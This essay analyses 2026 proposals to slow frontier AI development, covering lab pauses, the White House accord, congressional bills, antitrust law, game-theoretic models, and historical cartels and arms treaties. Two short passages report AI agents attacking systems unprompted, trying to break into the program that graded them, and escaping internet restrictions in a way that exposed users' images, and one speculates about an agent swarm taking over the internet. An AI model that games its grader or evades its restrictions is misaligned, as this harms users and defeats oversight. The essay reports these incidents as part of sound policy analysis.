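In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter was not binding, and no leading laboratory paused. A pause would have let OpenAI's competitors catch up with GPT-4 while OpenAI waited, much as Japan's horsepower cap let other car makers catch up with Nissan.

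Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that year were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone seriously, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

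At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and the commitments provided for no inspectors or penalties.

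In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to a unilateral pause. It argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful competitors pressed ahead, which is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma.

### From a conditional offer to a three-step plan

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted the laboratories to slow or pause training together so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. According to Fudan University, Anthropic also planned to bring officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors together to discuss how a pause might work. Nobody could yet meet its condition, because the laboratories had no way to verify one another's work.

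The next month, staff at several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,100 AI workers had signed by the time of the first press reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports more than 1,300 signatories by September. They asked for the means to slow development later without promising to slow their own work at the time.

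Amodei called for a slowdown in September and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

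His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as an employee would have. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law stands in the way.
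3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down but would help the laboratories verify one another's promises, as the June offer had required. Amodei noted that bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

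Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the promise on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He accepted that putting safety first would require sacrifices but thought they were worth making (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also voiced support for pacing. Cheng, in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026), called this a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories but saw other forces still pushing them to accelerate.

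The laboratories found it harder to agree on a method. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find it difficult to get every developer to accept one.

### The White House accord and the hotline with China

On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that each developer of frontier models should set up:

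1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and auditors and receives their reports.

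The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results. It also does not limit how fast companies develop models, so a company could comply fully while speeding up.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). According to the accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

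The same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline may help the two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds.

### Two companies delay their models

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic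 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. This directly limits recursive self-improvement, though only slightly.

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model crossed a new threshold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the two did not explain who would enforce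 this.

A cap needs a measure of intelligence that works for every company. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published figures also came from its own private code, so outsiders could not check them. Navies in the 1920s also had trouble verifying a ship's tonnage, but they had agreed on the definition of a ton.

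OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. The pause followed several safety incidents. In one, an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Altman has told staff that OpenAI may slow its most advanced work further and hopes that rivals will follow (Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*).

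Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable delay. All three have signed the White House accord, and leaders at Google and xAI have endorsed pacing in general terms.

### When a joint pause breaks antitrust law

Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies can coordinate their pace. Constantin observes that companies have nobody to ask for such a waiver in Europe. How much they need a waiver depends on the form a pause takes, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out in detail in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023).

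"Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 paper, proposes a scheme that starts with testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers are told of the failure and pause their own similar work. Researchers then study the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

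Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no promises | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | High; probably illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one shared auditor | High, but with a better defence |
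| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None from complying with it |

Developers that each decide on their own to pause are fairly safe under antitrust law because there is no agreement for a court to condemn, as when companies separately paused facial recognition. A contract between developers to pause would probably be illegal *per se* because its purpose would be to limit research and supply.

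If companies used a shared auditor instead of contracting directly with each other, much of the antitrust problem would remain, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead thinks a court might apply the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests. Courts already apply it to sports leagues, whose teams could not play without agreeing on rules. A 1993 law, since amended, also guarantees this treatment to qualifying standards bodies, and Felstead suggests that an auditor might count as one. But even under the rule of reason, a court that followed the *Professional Engineers* case would not count safety as a benefit.

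OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival raises the same legal problem. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the result might be an illegal agreement. The White House accord also carries some risk because competitors will meet regularly to set standards, although they have promised controls rather than a slower pace.

### The bills before Congress

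A law imposing the same pause on every company would avoid the antitrust problem. As of 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

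| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm to outsiders from their models' unintended actions, and allows limits on the growth of capabilities |

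The SAFE AI draft comes closest to a legal limit on the speed of AI development. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

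### What one laboratory can achieve alone

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published two models that help show what a common rule might add. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes three laboratories in one country during the period between AI that can do machine-learning engineering by itself and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. If all three choose half, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

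Each of the three laboratories has two reasons to go faster than they would choose together. It bears only a third of the danger its speed creates, and finishing early improves its chance of winning the market. A year's lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises that chance from a third to 55%.

The model adds up the danger over time as a total called cumulative hazard, and a total of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if a month of slower research would lower this total by at least

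*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of laboratories (3), *r* is how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later (0.25%), *κ* is the competitive value of arriving a month earlier (7.5%), and *π* is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner (a half). The result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a rule binds all three laboratories, none of them falls behind by waiting, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

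| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One almost stops, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

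The laboratory that almost stops achieves 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories, which isn't negligible for one laboratory. Removing its own share of the danger would lower the probability to about 61%, and the other two lower it further by slowing somewhat. But the laboratory has to give up nearly all its research on capabilities, far more than Anthropic gave up by delaying one training run.

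Gan also applies the model to the White House accord. If the accord's audits led every laboratory to raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond to the lower danger by racing harder. The accord could therefore reduce the danger without slowing any laboratory down, but it does not require an increase close to this size.

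Gan assumed the strength of the race by setting the value of arriving early so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on capabilities. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value would lead them to that choice. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of only 21 percentage points. The model also leaves out income from customers and competition from abroad.

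### Why a pause between countries gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. One is six months ahead, and the other makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn and needs 12 months to catch up.

In the model, both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause. The later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two has not changed. This leaves the leader less time to detect the secret programme and restart its own.

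Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the cheater needs *w* months to catch up. The chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 if they race, which is also what a cheater gets when the other side catches it in time. Cheating does not pay if

1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5, which simplifies to *mw* ≥ 0.383.

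A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a country that calculates this way, though if it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time.

Inspections also cost money. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and in the example it pays 27*m* for monitoring at rate *m*, so it will accept a rate of at most 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Worth the cost? |
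|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after catching a cheater, the limit falls to 10.9 months. A shared, verified programme of safety research raises the limit to 25.5 months, because both sides then have more to lose from a breach.

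Gan concedes that no evidence supports the specific values behind these payoffs, so the dates are only illustrative. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable. Because it depends on computing power continuing to grow, a pause that also limited new chips should last longer. Countries that are closer together in the race have less time from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost of monitoring the two would never reach an agreement.

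### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Amodei rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that each company or country can slow only itself, and that one that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer. But it also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile sites after 1987.

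Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still refused to negotiate, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

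Gan's model of two countries gives some support for a pause by the leader alone, but only a short one. A leader six months ahead can stop for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, and that the follower depends heavily on copying. If the follower relied on its own research, it would catch up in about six months.

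The leader could also try to widen its lead. In the same model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls might make a short American slowdown safer, but they could also make China less willing to join a longer one.

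### Safety as a commercial strategy

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or that it uses frightening predictions as marketing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated these suspicions in June. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic's support for coordinated pacing serves its commercial interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage, and a common slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. Anthropic also has much to protect. Reports of its prospectus in September described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, along with a warning that its technology could pose existential risks.

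But Anthropic's financial interests push it to go faster. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that the company entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. With commitments on that scale, it would lose a great deal if its models arrived late. Anthropic also supports outside evaluators, stronger state laws and continued liability, all of which would restrict it as well as its rivals.

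Mowshowitz instead criticizes Anthropic for still racing, an objection that applies even if everyone there is sincere. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field so that others copy its safety practices, though Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers those practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the acceleration. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the example would be weaker.

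### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group modelled such a delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei describes what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, while Lifland describes what the world gains. The gain is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold, so a company can make a real sacrifice without slowing the technology much.

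Lifland expects the waiting periods to have a larger effect. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Anthropic has so far adopted only the 14-day wait, as an experiment.

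## What made agreements hold or fail

AI companies have agreed to audits but not to a limit on how fast they develop AI. Rivals in the earlier races often went further, and some of their agreements lasted for decades. The table lists the main agreement or pause from each of the nine cases, or two where a pair of agreements worked very differently.

| Case | Limit | Parties | Who could see cheating | Cost of cheating | Outsiders | Duration | Did the public gain? |
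|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Intel software that competed with Windows | 2 | Microsoft, through PC makers | Loss of Windows support for new processors | Netscape, Sun | 1995 to at least 1998 | No |
| Search | Default search engine on Apple devices | 2 | Google, at once | About $20 billion a year by 2022 | Microsoft, Yahoo | Since about 2005 | No |
| Exhaust controls | Launch dates | Nearly all US car makers | All of them | Rivals' anger | Makers of exhaust devices | 1955–1969 | No |
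| Light bulbs | Bulb life, sales and territories | Most large makers outside the US | A shared laboratory | Fines | Luma, small Japanese workshops | 1924 to about 1939 | Mostly not |
| Car engines | Power of cars sold in Japan | Japan's car makers | Anyone who tested a car | Risk of a stricter law | Foreign makers | About 1989–2004 | Unclear |
| Facial recognition | Sales to police | 3, without an agreement | Almost nobody | Bad publicity | Clearview, NEC, Idemia | Since 2020, with exceptions | Little |
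| Battleships | Number, size and guns | 5 | Rival navies, except for exact weights | Rivals would build too | Smaller navies | 1922–1936 | Yes, in money saved |
| Nuclear weapons | Missiles and warheads | 2 | Both, by satellite and later by inspection | The other side would build more | China, Britain, France | 1972–2026, with gaps | Probably |
| Gene splicing | Two kinds of experiment | Biologists everywhere | Colleagues, once someone published | Reputation | None known | July 1974 to February 1975 | Probably |
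| Biological weapons | Germs and toxins for hostile use | Most states | Almost nobody | Very little | A few states | Since 1975, though the Soviet Union cheated from the start | Partly |
| Frontier AI | Internal controls and audits, not speed | 6 | Each company's auditors | No set penalty | Chinese developers | Since September 2026 | Too early to tell |

An agreement can last a long time without benefiting the public. The exhaust pact lasted as long as the Washington Treaty, and Google has paid Apple for longer than either lasted. These eleven agreements are too few, and differ in too many ways, to isolate what made them hold or fail. Economists and political scientists have studied larger sets of agreements.

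### How long cartels last

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. The exhaust pact and the Phoebus cartel lasted almost twice as long, though the comparison is rough because none of the 81 sold final consumer goods.

Almost 80% of the cartels ended when antitrust authorities stepped in. About a sixth had already broken up because members cheated or outsiders took too much of the market. These figures overstate the law's effect, since some members confessed only after their cartel had stopped being profitable. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the European Commission about its methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its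 methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

Levenstein and Suslow estimated the risk that a cartel would end in any given year, to find out what shortens a cartel's life. In their model, a one-unit rise in some feature of the cartel multiplies this risk by *e*^*β*, where *β* is estimated from the data. They made separate estimates for cartels that the authorities broke up and for those that fell apart or had a member confess.

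The number of members, which ranged from 2 to 35, had no clear effect on whether a cartel fell apart. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members that sold less than their share, usually by making any firm that sold too much buy from the others. These cartels were less likely to fall apart. About a fifth had retaliated against a member for cheating, and these were more likely to fall apart. Retaliation may not have been the cause, because a cartel whose members disagree about the terms will probably see both more retaliation and an earlier end. The risk of falling apart also rose when a member could not cover its interest payments, since a firm close to bankruptcy cannot wait for future profits.

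Trade associations helped cartels hold together but made it easier for the authorities to catch them. The American car makers' association, for example, coordinated launch dates but also kept the minutes that prosecutors later quoted.

The same two economists, Levenstein and Suslow, had earlier surveyed dozens of other studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). They found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. They also looked closely at 50 cartels in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third of these cartels, disputes over terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth.

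Several statistical studies in the survey attribute a much larger share of cartel breakups, between 24% and 59%, to "cheating and disagreement". But that category combines secret defection with open disputes over who gets what. The case studies separate the two, and they suggest that secret defection, the main danger in the prisoner's dilemma, breaks up fewer cartels than outside competitors and bargaining problems do. Phoebus, for example, had more trouble with Luma, an outside competitor, than with its own members' long-lived bulbs.

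### Why inspections can prevent a treaty

Unlike firms, states need not fear antitrust law, and rival states would save money by building fewer weapons, yet they rarely agree to do so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets that help the other side win a war.

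In their model, one country could try to build a weapon in secret. In each period its effort succeeds with probability *λ*, and everyone then learns of the weapon. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other country detects it with probability *τ*. The effort costs *k*, and success is worth *G* more than being caught. *S* is the most that the other country can offer as a reward for compliance, and *δ* is the weight that both put on the next period. A deal can work only if

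*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, a 21% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 20%, the other country needs a 61% chance of detection.

Suppose that satellites alone give a 15% chance of detecting cheating, so the deal needs inspectors. Suppose also that inspectors who raised the chance above 50% would learn so much about the country's bases that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The two countries can then agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because inspectors could watch everything.

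Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three rivalries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to watch Germany. The great powers therefore limited battleships, which spies could track, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

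These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the conflict over inspections explains. That conflict can't explain why Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, since Japan wanted a larger fleet whether or not anyone could verify the limits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides must be open to a deal before its enforcement matters.

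### Weapons that look like civilian products

Some technologies make this conflict much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rated 24 weapons technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty when the technology is widespread.

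| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of verification | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites today: almost no treaties |

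Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from rockets for launching satellites. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the two were hard to distinguish. By the 1970s both superpowers kept their missiles in underground silos and launched satellites from very different sites above ground, so they could limit missiles without limiting space launches.

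Frontier AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. But Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, on which most hopes of verifying an AI treaty rest.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Many note that software is harder to track than uranium, that private firms dominate AI, and that no event like Hiroshima has yet produced agreement about the danger of AI. One of the more hopeful works, by Baker, argues that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips.

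Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI the harder case on most of them. Dasdan also scores several problems by how hard they are to solve through coordination, and AI scores as harder than climate change and nuclear weapons. Proof-checking software has confirmed the arithmetic, but the ratings are Dasdan's own judgements. Counting biological arms control as a success is also generous, given the size of the Soviet weapons programme.

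### Technologies that people left alone

Studies of treaties and cartels miss cases where people abandoned a technology without any agreement. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible examples, though he says many need much more study. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay on the project, mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and an early Soviet internet. It also reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

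Maas finds that restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to develop and earn nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI largely lacks the first two conditions, because companies can sell each new model and several of them are competing.

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which the incentive to go ahead was very large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three that it has investigated:

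| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and public protest |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

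AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. But it questions how tempted anyone was to go ahead, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever did. By contrast, a firm that builds the best AI model can charge for it. If the estimate is even roughly right, the vaccine example also shows that restraint can lead to deaths.

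### Six conditions and the cases that fit them worst

The number of parties to an agreement may matter less where an institution already connects them, although agreements should be easier to keep when there are few parties. The gene-splicing pause is the clearest exception, since biologists everywhere were asked to wait and nobody has found a breach. Biologists had journals and a common funder. Microsoft and Netscape could not agree even though there were only two of them. In one study in Levenstein and Suslow's survey, 64% of American cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, against 52% of smaller ones. Large cartels often had a trade association to organise them.

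When Chrysler broke the exhaust pact, its rivals saw at once but could do little about it, and the pact failed. Being able to see violations seems to matter much more between states. In the 1970s the Soviet Union largely kept to the limits on missile launchers, which American satellites could count, but it broke the ban on biological weapons by secretly building a huge programme that nobody could inspect. The two agreements differed in other ways, but both involved the same government facing the same rival.

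Japan's horsepower limit had no penalty and still lasted about 15 years, because every car maker feared a stricter law. Penalties can still help if the parties agree on them beforehand. In an earlier study of cartels between the world wars, Suslow found that those with their own penalties lasted longer. This is consistent with the later finding that retaliation is associated with collapse. Under a scale of fines such as Phoebus used, members know what a breach will cost, whereas a price war usually means that they no longer agree on the terms.

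Whether a party cheats on an agreement depends on how much it thinks it will gain, which its rival may misjudge. American officials gave up biological weapons partly because they thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders cheated on an enormous scale even though they had a nuclear arsenal too.

The Washington Treaty had no outside enforcer, yet the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped ships under it. For firms, a legislature can bind every company to the same limit, but outside authorities can also break up agreements, as antitrust authorities did with most of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample. The National Institutes of Health had leverage over the biologists it funded, but not over Genentech.

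Leaving a close substitute unrestricted may make an agreement easier to keep but less effective. The superpowers could accept the 1963 test ban because it let them go on testing underground. This helped the ban to last, but it also meant that the ban did little to slow weapons development. Similarly, navies turned to cruisers after the 1922 naval limits, and the superpowers put more warheads on each missile after the 1972 missile limits.

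### Missing cartels and forgotten weapons

Nobody has a full list of cartels. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share that authorities uncover at between 10% and 33%. Convicted cartels are unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of all cartels last one year and half last ten, and authorities have a 5% chance of catching each cartel in any year it runs. They will catch 5% of the one-year cartels and about 40% of the ten-year ones, so nearly nine-tenths of the cartels they catch will be long-lived.

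Levenstein and Suslow accept that this may make their average too high. It could also be too low, because the most careful cartels may last longest and never be discovered. And any sample of convicted cartels will tend to make it look as if the authorities end most cartels.

Company archives tell historians more about successful cartels than about failed attempts, because successful cartels leave more records. Microsoft's failed offer to Netscape is an exception, but it is well documented only because the government sued. Other firms have probably made similar offers in meetings that left no record.

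Historical records cover the weapons that states built better than those they abandoned. A project that a government quietly dropped may appear only in a footnote, so Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been. But lists of abandoned technologies can make restraint look more common than it was, because some projects ended when they proved too expensive or did not work.

Secret breaches also make agreements look more successful than they were. If no Soviet scientist had defected and the Soviet Union had not collapsed, the ban on biological weapons might still look like a treaty its members had kept.
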